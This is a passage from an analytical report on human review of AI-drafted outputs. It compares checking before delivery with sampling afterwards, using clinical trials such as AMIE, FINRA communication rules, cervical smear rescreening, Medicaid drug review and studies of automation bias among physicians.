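AMIE has since interviewed real patients, but under a different safeguard. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports on 100 adults who used AMIE before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, according to *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026).

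In Boston, AMIE told patients their possible diagnoses directly, with a disclaimer, while a physician watched each conversation live. The physician could stop the chat if, for example, AMIE seemed likely to cause harm, and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards to correct any errors. This is supervision with a stop control, because nobody had to approve the diagnoses before the patient read them.

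No physician had to stop a chat. Three times, the supervisor spoke up to clarify or correct something, such as AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a Live Well News article on the published version, reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. It is encouraging that no chat was stopped, but the clinic excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

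In the 98 real clinic cases that the researchers analysed, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases but ranked it first in only 56%. In the simulation, AMIE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 81.7% of cases. The 56% and 81.7% figures are not directly comparable, because the studies used different versions of AMIE and judged its answers differently. Still, the lower figure suggests that reviewers might have more to correct in a real clinic than they had with the actors.

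The trial also revealed a practical problem with showing clinicians the evidence. Research staff emailed each transcript and summary to the clinician who would see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had no chance to read either one before the appointment. Some who did read them disliked having to prepare twice for the same patient because the transcript arrived outside their usual preparation time. Brodeur and colleagues expect connecting AMIE to the clinic's record system to help.

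Some services already have clinicians check an AI's work before they treat real patients. Vedadi and colleagues describe K Health, an online clinic whose chatbot interviews patients and suggests diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician reviews the transcript and deals with the patient, and nobody gets a prescription until a physician has reviewed the case.

In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a larger trial of Google's AI with the healthcare company Included Health. Google has since said that the study has launched. It will compare the AI with standard practice for real patients. The announcement does not specify whether a clinician must approve the AI's advice before patients see it, so the trial may not show how well review before delivery works.

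### Conditions for a real check

A reviewer needs competence in the field, but competence alone is not enough. AMIE's overseers were experienced physicians, and their edits still made some good diagnoses worse. Reviewers should also practise on drafts from the system they will oversee, using cases with known answers, so that they learn which mistakes to look for and when to leave a draft alone.

Reviewers also need the source material, because they can't know the facts about a particular person from expertise alone. Suppose a physician sees only a draft telling a patient with arthritis to take 15 mg of methotrexate each morning. A competent physician should notice that the drug is normally taken weekly. But if the draft correctly says "every Monday" and the patient's prescription is for 10 mg, the physician can't spot the error, since 15 mg is an ordinary weekly dose. To check the dose, they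 need the prescription on the same screen as the draft.

Checking the source takes time, even when the draft is good. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases and rated them about as highly as their own work. They still had to verify everything because they remained responsible for it, which limited the time they could save. A manager who sets review targets as if good drafts need only a glance is in effect asking reviewers to approve drafts they haven't checked. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), Scult, Havlik and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output fails at scale.

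A reviewer must also be free to refuse, and there must be another way to handle the case if they do. The overseers declined to send AMIE's message in 4 of 60 cases. At that rate, a clinic handling 300 cases a week would need about 20 extra consultations. If it has no appointments available, its physicians will be under pressure to approve drafts they would otherwise reject.

Software for answering patient-portal messages usually makes it easy to reject an AI draft. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the clinician sees the patient's message beside the draft and can edit the draft or write a new reply. In three trials in working hospital systems, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of the drafts. The low rates may mean that the drafts were poor, but they also show that clinicians felt able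 to ignore them. A screen that offers only a send button makes rejecting a draft harder, because the clinician must leave the normal workflow to write a different answer.

A record of changes lets a clinic see how its reviewers use their freedom to change drafts. If a physician approves 500 drafts in a row without an edit, the drafts may be excellent or the physician may have stopped reading them. The clinic can't tell which from the approval rate alone, so someone has to compare a sample of the approved drafts with the patients' records.

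## How checking beforehand differs from sampling afterwards

A clinic uses two safeguards if its physicians read each draft before the patient does and someone later checks a sample of the approved drafts against patients' records for errors the physicians missed. Many organisations use only one of these. Those that only sample afterwards can learn about a faulty output but can't stop it from reaching people.

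### Four times to check

A deployer can have a person check every output or only selected ones before delivery, check a sample after delivery, or look at an output only when someone complains.

| Timing | What it can prevent | What it can measure | What it can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output, before delivery | Harm from any error the reviewer notices | How often reviewers change drafts, but not how often they miss errors | The draft, before anyone relies on it |
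| Selected outputs, before delivery | Harm from errors noticed in the selected outputs | The error rate among the selected outputs only | The selected drafts |
| A sample, after delivery | Repeats of a fault, once someone fixes its cause | The error rate across all outputs, if the sample is random | Reversible harm to people the deployer can reach |
| On complaint | Repeats of a fault that someone reports | Very little, because many errors produce no complaint | The complainant's own case, if it is not too late |

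A deployer that finds a fault by sampling can protect later recipients by correcting the model or its instructions. It can also search its records for the same fault and contact everyone affected, including people outside the sample.

Complaints bring in facts that no reviewer has. Marta, for example, knew that the missed payment was not hers. The GDPR's right to human intervention also depends on the applicant asking for it. But people complain only about errors they recognise. A patient whose clinic tells her to take methotrexate every morning may not complain until she feels ill.

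A deployer can also change the timing of review as it gains experience. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot and the English law firm Garfield.Law both planned to start by checking every output and move to sampling later.

### How many errors reach people

The difference between prior review and sampling is easy to calculate. Let N be the number of outputs, p the share of outputs that contain a harmful error, d the detection rate, and s the share of outputs that the deployer samples after delivery.

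There are Np harmful errors in total. With prior review, reviewers miss a share 1 − d of them, so Np(1 − d) reach people. With later sampling, all Np reach people. The sample contains about sNp of them, and reviewers find about sNpd.

Suppose a clinic's model writes 10,000 replies, 2% of which contain a harmful error, and reviewers detect 60% of the errors in the replies they read. If they review every reply before the clinic sends it, they stop 120 of the 200 harmful replies and let 80 through. If they instead sample 5% of replies afterwards, all 200 get through. The reviewers then read 500 replies, about ten of which contain a harmful error, and find about six.

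Reviewers find one harmful error for every 83 replies they read, whether they check replies beforehand or sample them afterwards. Sampling finds fewer errors in total because reviewers read a twentieth as many replies, and the errors it finds have already reached patients. A reviewer with only 500 replies to read could spend more time on each, but even one who caught every error in them would find only about ten of the 200.

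The benefit of prior review depends heavily on d, and the 60% here is only an illustration. In the patient-portal simulation, participants caught no planted error more than 35% of the time. At a rate of 35%, prior review would let 130 of the 200 errors through.

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce, as AMIE's overseers did when they edited its diagnoses. If the clinic's reviewers put a harmful error into 0.5% of the 9,800 sound replies, they would add 49 errors, and 129 would reach patients instead of 80. At about 1.2%, the new errors would cancel out the 120 that the reviewers stopped. Sampling afterwards cannot add errors this way, because nobody edits the replies.

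### What a sample can reveal

Sampling is much better at detecting a new fault than at protecting individuals. Suppose an update makes the model confuse weekly and daily doses in one reply out of 200. Let q be the prevalence of this fault, here 0.5%, and n the number of replies sampled.

The chance that a sampled reply contains the fault and the reviewer notices it is qd, so the chance of noticing the fault at least once in n replies is 1 − (1 − qd)^n. If the reviewer notices the fault in 60% of the replies that contain it, that chance is about 78% with 500 replies and 95% with 1,000.

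N does not appear in this formula, so a sample of 500 gives practically the same chance of noticing the fault whether the model has written 10,000 replies or a million. A large service can therefore monitor itself by reading a tiny share of its output. But the number of people affected grows with N. In a service that sends a million replies, 5,000 people would receive the dosing error before the reviewers looked at their sample.

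The 78% is the chance of noticing at least one instance of the fault, but a reviewer who notices only one might dismiss it as a one-off. The chance of noticing at least two is only about 44%. Sampling will also usually miss rare faults, including ones that could kill someone. If a fault affects one reply in 10,000, checking a sample of 500 has about a 3% chance of revealing it.

A random sample also gives a rough estimate of the overall error rate. If reviewers find six harmful errors in 500 replies, the estimated rate is 1.2%, or 2% after allowing for the errors they miss. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.7% to 4.4%. The correction also works only if the clinic knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

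Some faults are very hard to see in a single case. Suppose a lender's model proposes refusing self-employed applicants slightly more often than their finances justify. A loan officer could reasonably approve each proposed refusal, because it is based on a real weakness such as uneven income. An analyst with 300 decisions can see the difference by comparing self-employed applicants with employees who have similar earnings and debts. Reading the 300 files one after another, without comparing them, may reveal no more than the original reviews did.

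Dividing the work among reviewers can hide a pattern too. If the dosing fault appears in 50 of 10,000 drafts and ten physicians share the reading, each will correct about three. Each may regard these as ordinary slips, so nobody will tell the software supplier. A weekly comparison of the physicians' corrections would bring the 30 cases together.

Prior review and sampling therefore complement each other. Prior review protects the person about to receive the output, while sampling helps the deployer find out which mistakes recur and whether reviewers are catching them. Sampling results can also improve prior review. Once the clinic knows that the model confuses weekly and daily doses, it can tell physicians to check for that mistake, or have software flag any daily methotrexate dose.

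### When a later correction is good enough

Finding an error after delivery is good enough if the deployer finds it quickly, can reach the person affected and can reverse the harm. A mistaken bank fee usually meets all three conditions. If software misreads a payment date and charges a customer $35 for paying late, the bank can refund the money within a few days, correct its records and look for other customers with the same problem. But even a small fee can do lasting damage if it empties an account on the day the rent is due.

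Sampling afterwards may catch a wrong dose too late to prevent harm. Suppose an arthritis patient receives an instruction on Monday to take 15 mg of methotrexate every morning instead of once a week, and a physician finds the error in Friday's sample. By then the patient may already have taken 75 mg instead of 15 mg. The clinic can phone her to stop her taking more and arrange treatment, but it may be unable to undo the damage to her bone marrow.

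Legal advice often falls between these cases because the harm can be reversed only for a time. If a chatbot fails to tell a dismissed worker that she has two weeks to bring a claim, a weekly check could find the omission in time, but a monthly check could come too late. The deployer also has to know who she is in order to warn her, and it won't if she asked anonymously on a public website.

Checking a sample quickly helps only the people whose errors reviewers find. If reviewers check 5% of cases and catch 60% of the errors in them, they have a 3% chance of finding any particular error. So the dismissed worker would probably miss her deadline even if the company checked its sample every evening. Later correction works better when the affected person can also see the mistake, as with a fee on a bank statement, or when many errors share a cause that the deployer can search for.

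The same reasoning supports Anthropic's decision to let some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, take effect without prior review. A mistaken payment mainly costs the insurer, which can look for such mistakes in a later audit.

### How American securities firms use both methods

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) uses audience size to decide which messages from broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or themselves, need advance approval.

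Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a written message sent to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication. A registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must approve most retail communications before the firm uses them. The exceptions include posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. A message to 25 or fewer retail investors is correspondence, which the firm may review after sending.

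FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets a firm use correspondence without reviewing all of it first, under certain conditions. The firm must have procedures to identify customer complaints, instructions, and money or securities in its correspondence. It must review these and certain other subjects, and it decides how much else to review according to risk. If it does not review everything beforehand, it must train its staff in its procedures, document the training, and monitor whether they follow the procedures. The firm must record who did each review, when, which message they read and what they did about any significant problem. FINRA adds that "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review".

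This division is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. A broker can send one client a letter recommending a fund without prior review, while an advertisement for the same fund needs approval. Anthropic requires prior review of the recommendation because it is individual advice, but does not require it for general information. The reason to check advertisements first is that a misleading one can reach thousands of people, so a single check prevents a lot of harm. The reason to check personal recommendations first is that the recipient is more likely to act on them.

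In guidance from May 2024, FINRA explains that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications (those sent only to institutional investors, such as large pension plans), depending on the nature of the messages and how many people receive them. If a chatbot gives the same paragraph promoting a fund to 30 retail investors in a month, a principal would normally have to approve the paragraph first, but if it writes a different answer for each client, each answer looks like correspondence.

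That result is hard to defend when every answer comes from the same model. A chatbot that tells 10,000 clients, each in slightly different words, that a fund cannot lose money does as much damage as an advertisement making the same claim. Counting the recipients of each message made sense when brokers wrote their own letters, because one broker's mistake did not appear in the others' letters.

### FINRA's evidence and its proposed change

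FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) contains unusually good data on the problems that remain after prior approval. Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, some at least ten business days before use and others within ten business days after use. A principal must approve each one before the firm files it.

From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first use, and found that 10% did not comply with its standards. Qualified principals had therefore approved roughly 17,000 faulty communications. The share of faults they caught is unknown, because nobody counted the ones they corrected before filing. Some of the faults they missed may also have been harmless.

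Of the 4,501 communications that firms filed before use, 24% did not comply. Firms in their first year, which must file widely distributed material in advance, produced 889 of the roughly 1,080 faulty filings, so the higher rate does not mean that filing beforehand makes communications worse.

Later review can also be slow. In 2025 FINRA took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after use, down from 38 in 2023. A firm that waits the full ten business days to file could therefore run a misleading advertisement for about five weeks before FINRA replies.

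In July 2026 FINRA proposed ending the general requirement for a principal to approve retail communications before use. Firms would instead write procedures to decide which categories need prior approval. FINRA argues that the current requirement is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because firms can produce so many so quickly. A firm would have to consider eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the qualifications of whoever prepared the message, whether it recommends an investment, whether it appears tailored to an individual, and any history of problems.

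The proposal would also let funds publish certain performance rankings and comparisons that they created themselves before FINRA has seen them. FINRA acknowledges that more investors could act on misleading information before it is corrected, but considers the risk low. About 13% of filings of this kind broke its standards, compared with 24% of all filings made before use. This comparison makes the 13% rate look too low, because new firms raised the 24% figure. The 13% rate is slightly higher than the rate for communications that firms already file after use.

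A better argument for the change is that a principal who must approve every harmless post has less time to review complicated products, and FINRA would still hold firms responsible for everything they publish. Investors' losses are also mostly financial, so a firm can compensate them, although someone who has lost their retirement savings may wait a long time for the money. According to its agenda of 12 October 2026, FINRA was still reviewing comments and planned to submit the change to the Securities and Exchange Commission in the second quarter of 2027. Prior approval remains the rule until then.

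Relying more on later review would require better sampling than some firms now do. FINRA's *Communications with the Public*, a summary of its inspection findings, describes firms that checked electronic messages without selecting adequate samples or searching for targeted keywords. Some did business in languages other than English but did not review messages in those languages. Reading more English messages would not show these firms what they had told clients in other languages.

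### Rescreening cervical smears

Medical laboratories in the United States combine features of both methods by reviewing a sample of results before reporting them. A technician examines cells from the cervix. A physician must confirm the result if the cells look abnormal, but the laboratory can usually report a normal result without a second opinion, so a missed cancer could go unnoticed for years.

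To find such misses, a qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the negative cases. The laboratory must finish this second check before it reports those patients' results. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, calls this prospective rescreening. The selection includes random cases and, where possible, cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. The first screener should not know which slides a colleague will recheck, because the screener might examine those more carefully.

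Rescreening directly protects only a few patients. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 negative cases, of which 100 are really abnormal, and the second screener detects 60% of the abnormal slides they see. A random 10% sample would contain about ten abnormal slides, and the second screener would find about six. The other 94 or so patients would still receive a false negative. Including more high-risk patients in the sample would improve this result somewhat.

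The larger benefit is learning which screeners miss abnormalities. The laboratory must use the results when it evaluates each person's work, and it can retrain screeners or have them read fewer slides. The six patients also get a correct result, which would come too late if the laboratory drew the same sample a month later. A clinic using AI would get the same two benefits by checking a random share of the replies it would otherwise send unread, but this would delay those replies.

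When a patient has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. If it finds a discrepancy that affects her current care, it must tell her physician and issue a corrected report. Because this check targets patients with a new diagnosis, it can find errors that a small random sample would probably miss.

### Prescriptions before and after dispensing

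Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, requires checks on drug use both before and after drugs are dispensed. *§ 456.705 Prospective drug review*, in the online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires states to arrange a review before a pharmacy fills or delivers each prescription, with some exceptions. The review looks for problems such as a wrong dose, a dangerous combination of drugs, an allergy, or a disease that makes the drug unsafe.

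The dose check can expose a methotrexate error with simple arithmetic. The regulation defines dosage as the strength of the drug multiplied by the quantity, divided by the number of days it should last. A patient who takes 15 mg once a week needs 24 tablets of 2.5 mg for 28 days, or about 2.1 mg a day. If the prescriber writes "daily" by mistake, the prescription comes to 168 tablets, or 15 mg a day. That is seven times as much, so a program with a suitable limit can flag it without information about what the prescriber intended.

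A person still has to act on the warning. In Texas, the claims system sends the pharmacist a message, according to the Texas Vendor Drug Program's *Prospective Drug Utilization Review*. The message can include information the pharmacist would not otherwise have, particularly when the patient uses several pharmacies. This is a useful model for reviewing AI advice, because software checks every case against fixed limits and a qualified person deals with the warnings. It fails if that person ignores them, as the pharmacist did in the fatal methotrexate case.

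The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 456.709 Retrospective drug use review* (2013) also requires states to analyse claims at least quarterly for patterns among physicians, pharmacists and patients, or in the use of particular drugs. For example, a pharmacist who sees one unusually long course of sleeping pills may accept the prescriber's explanation, but a review of three months of claims could show that the same physician prescribes long courses to nearly everyone.

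States then use what they learn to prevent further errors. They can send reminders about a particular patient or drug, arrange a face-to-face discussion with the prescriber, or monitor that prescriber more closely. A quarterly analysis comes too late to help a patient who mistakenly took methotrexate every day in January, but it could lead a clinic to correct the template that caused the error.

### Holding only the doubtful cases

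Some developers hope to get most of the protection of prior review with much less work by holding only low-confidence outputs. The software gives each draft a confidence score, sends the high-scoring drafts immediately, and passes the rest to a reviewer. It can calculate the score by, for example, prompting the model to rate its own confidence, or generating several answers and measuring how closely they agree.

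Whether this works depends on c, the share of all harmful errors that are in the held drafts. Reviewers stop Npcd errors, and Np(1 − cd) reach people. Suppose the clinic holds 2,000 of its 10,000 drafts and these contain 70% of the harmful errors. At 60% detection, reviewers stop 84 errors and let 116 through. That is 70% of the errors they would stop by reading every draft, with 20% of the reading. If the lighter workload raised their detection rate to 80%, they would stop 112 errors, almost as many as the 120 they would stop by reading everything at 60% detection.

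The advantage disappears if the model is often confidently wrong. If its confidence scores contain no information about harmful errors, only 20% of those errors will be in the held drafts. Reviewers will stop 24 and the other 176 will get through, which is no better than choosing 2,000 drafts at random. If the model is more confident about its harmful errors than about its other answers, the result will be worse than random.

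Models will probably make some errors confidently. A model has no reason to doubt its answer if it was never given a relevant fact, such as a patient's allergy. If medical guidance has changed since its training, it may give the old advice every time, so comparing several answers will show perfect agreement. ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that one of its invented cases was real. A newer model would be less likely to make that mistake, but a model's assurance is still a poor substitute for looking up the case.

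A confidence score also does not measure how much harm an error would do. A model might give a low score to its wording of a sleep tip and a high score to a dose of methotrexate. The software would then send the tip to a physician and the dose straight to the patient. The eight factors in FINRA's proposal concern matters such as the product, the audience and the author's record, and do not include the drafter's confidence. A firm can assess them without relying on the drafter to judge its own work.

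Reviewers who see only doubtful drafts will not discover that the selection has failed. They may correct many errors and conclude that the system works well, while errors in the drafts the software was confident about go out unread. The clinic therefore needs to check a random sample of the drafts that the software sent automatically. In the example, reviewers would find about two harmful errors in a sample of 500 if the software had held back 70% of all harmful errors for review, and about six if it had held back only 20%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the clinic would need several samples before it could trust the scores, and new samples after each update to the model.

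Smear laboratories already follow this approach. They send every abnormal result for confirmation and recheck a share of those that looked normal. A clinic could improve on it by holding certain replies for a physician to review whatever their score, such as any that start, stop or change a drug. It could then use the score to choose which of the less dangerous replies a physician reads. If a reply scored as confident in that group is wrong, the clinic is more likely to still be able to correct the mistake.

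## How often reviewers catch errors, and who answers for those they miss

Researchers measure real detection rates by planting errors in AI advice and counting how many reviewers notice, or by comparing people given sound advice with people given faulty advice. The results depend heavily on the task. Physicians checking replies to patients missed most of the planted errors, while people checking dictated notes removed most of the serious ones.

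### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues ran the patient-portal simulation and published it in npj Digital Medicine in 2025. According to PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, they recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each physician handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics reports that one draft misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

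The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 corrected all four. Five noticed the ketoacidosis. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's drafts and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and still left the error in. An edit therefore shows that a reviewer looked at the draft, but not that they checked the part containing the error.

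The study was small, and the patients were fictional, so a careless reply could not hurt anyone. The study also had no comparison group of physicians who answered without AI. Some participants might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply themselves.

Records from real clinics are more encouraging. In the Stanford messages, Chen and colleagues found that the drafts clinicians chose to use had 60% fewer errors, averaging 0.27 per draft instead of 0.69. Clinicians seem to discard many bad drafts. But the drafts they used still had about one error for every four. The researchers had expected subtle mistakes in clinical reasoning to get through more often than obvious flaws. Software counted the errors, so the figures include its false alarms.

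A reviewer can miss errors and still send a better answer than they would have written alone. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine Indian eye surgeons to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and another told the model how to revise its draft. The surgeons who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Other surgeons in the study, who didn't know how their colleagues had produced the answers, rated the edited ones as more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm than those written from scratch. They judged 14 of the answers written from scratch harmful, but only seven of the edited ones.

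Part of the advantage may come from length, because the surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters and the edited ones 335. The surgeons also left in some advice they would not have given themselves. One surgeon, who normally tells patients to wait two weeks after surgery before washing their hair, left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

### Wrong suggestions on breast scans

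The clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. They saw each scan beside a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

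| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that bad advice can mislead experts, though Sánchez warns against using these percentages to estimate how often it does so in ordinary screening. The researchers invented the suggestions, made 30% of them wrong in the main part of the test, and used readings that did not affect anyone's care.

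Reviewers can also rely too much on an AI system when it does not flag a problem. In a 2026 study that Sánchez describes, Taib and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers examine 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

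Yet AI can improve screening overall. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced workload by 44%. A tool that misleads reviewers when it is wrong can still help more patients than it harms if it is right often enough. Sánchez suggests such tools work well partly because a radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the software has marked. Checking a written diagnosis, by contrast, takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez's explanation is plausible, but the trials did not test it.

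### Doctors advised by language models

A language model's errors can mislead even physicians trained to use AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

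Physicians who received only unmodified advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of those given faulty advice probably never read it. Because all the participants had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

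A doctor may agree with an AI's wrong suggestion because the case is difficult, rather than because the suggestion misled them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) allowed for this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some.

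When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and in 38.8% if they could not. Much of the apparent deference was therefore error the doctors would have made anyway. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much seeing the suggestion misled them. Seeing the assistant's suggestions also raised the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The doctors without AI could not look anything up, which makes this benefit seem larger than it would be in a normal clinic. One of the three researchers was affiliated with the assistant's maker.

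Reviewers can also reject good advice, as AMIE's overseers did when they edited correct diagnoses. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, also covered by Sánchez, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Fluent writing can make a mistake harder to notice. Some of the trainee family doctors in Germany interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named fluent and plausible wording as a source of bias. Three recalled cases in which a model's answer had nearly swayed them too much.

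People may also think they have checked an output when they have not tested the part that could be wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed faults that caused no visible failure. Some made only generic checks, and others found evidence of the fault but misinterpreted it. A physician who checks a draft's tone and spelling but not its dose makes a similar mistake.

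Omissions leave nothing in the draft that looks wrong. They are also common, and Chen and colleagues point out that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's question and apply a separate checklist to find them. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, reviewed research on software that turns consultations into medical notes. Reported rates suggested that the software invented 1.47% of the sentences in its notes and left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Researchers judged 44% of the inventions and 16.7% of the omissions serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

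Reviewers do much better when they have something definite to compare the text with. O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone checking dictation only has to check whether the text matches what the speaker said, while someone reviewing a reply to a patient must decide whether the advice is right and whether anything is missing.

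AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, explains that clinicians may become less vigilant if a model rarely makes mistakes, and so miss the few that occur. If 2% of drafts contain a harmful error, a reviewer reads about 50 drafts for every one that contains such an error. After several weeks of sound drafts, reading the next one less carefully can feel like a sensible use of time. With a better model, fewer errors will reach the reviewer, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of them, so the effect on patients is hard to predict.

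Tiredness and time pressure make this worse. AHRQ warns that people rely on automation more when they are busy, and hospitals often introduce AI because their staff are overworked. Reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education.

Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and found that it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. A clinic would therefore not solve the problem by hiding that a model wrote the draft.

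Long use of AI might also weaken the skills that reviewers need. Sánchez discusses a study of 19 experienced doctors who performed colonoscopies at four Polish centres. In procedures without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI software, and 22.4% in the three months after. The study had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the fall.

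### Reviewers who do not look

The people in all these experiments had at least some reason to read the material. Other reviewers fail because they approve a decision without opening the file. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors did this at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A former company doctor told them, "We literally click and submit."

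The reporters described a system called PXDX that let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds in batches. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* cites the investigation's finding that doctors used the system to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to an excerpt in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month, or about 3,000 per working day.

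Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", ProPublica noted. The company said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. When Rucker and colleagues asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect".

The company's explanation accounts for fast approvals better than fast refusals. A doctor might not need the patient's file to see that a diagnosis code does not match a covered test, but the file could show that the office entered the wrong code or that the patient had an unusual reason for the test. Nobody can find that out in 1.2 seconds. If the reported average is accurate, the doctors cannot have considered most of these patients individually.

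Matching codes does not require a language model, but an insurer could use the same arrangement to approve refusals that a model proposes. Training reviewers to spot AI errors would not help if they never open the files. The deployer would have to change the targets and the software, for example by disabling batch refusals. It could also compare the number of decisions with the hours that reviewers worked, which would reveal the worst cases and require no medical knowledge.

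### Attempts to improve detection

Some researchers recommend that reviewers reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's, to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. After the physician and the model had each assessed a case, the software listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

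Physicians who judged the case before seeing the AI's answer scored 82%, those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The group that saw the AI's answer first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

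This is weaker evidence against judging first than it seems, because the researchers planted no errors and the model alone scored close to 90%, so an early look at its answer usually helped. Judging first might still protect a physician when the model is badly wrong. In the trial, the physician's diagnoses also anchored the model's. In a sample of cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the model did. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the physician's answer from the model until the model has produced its own.

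A warning about a particular output has worked better. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other companies' models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9).

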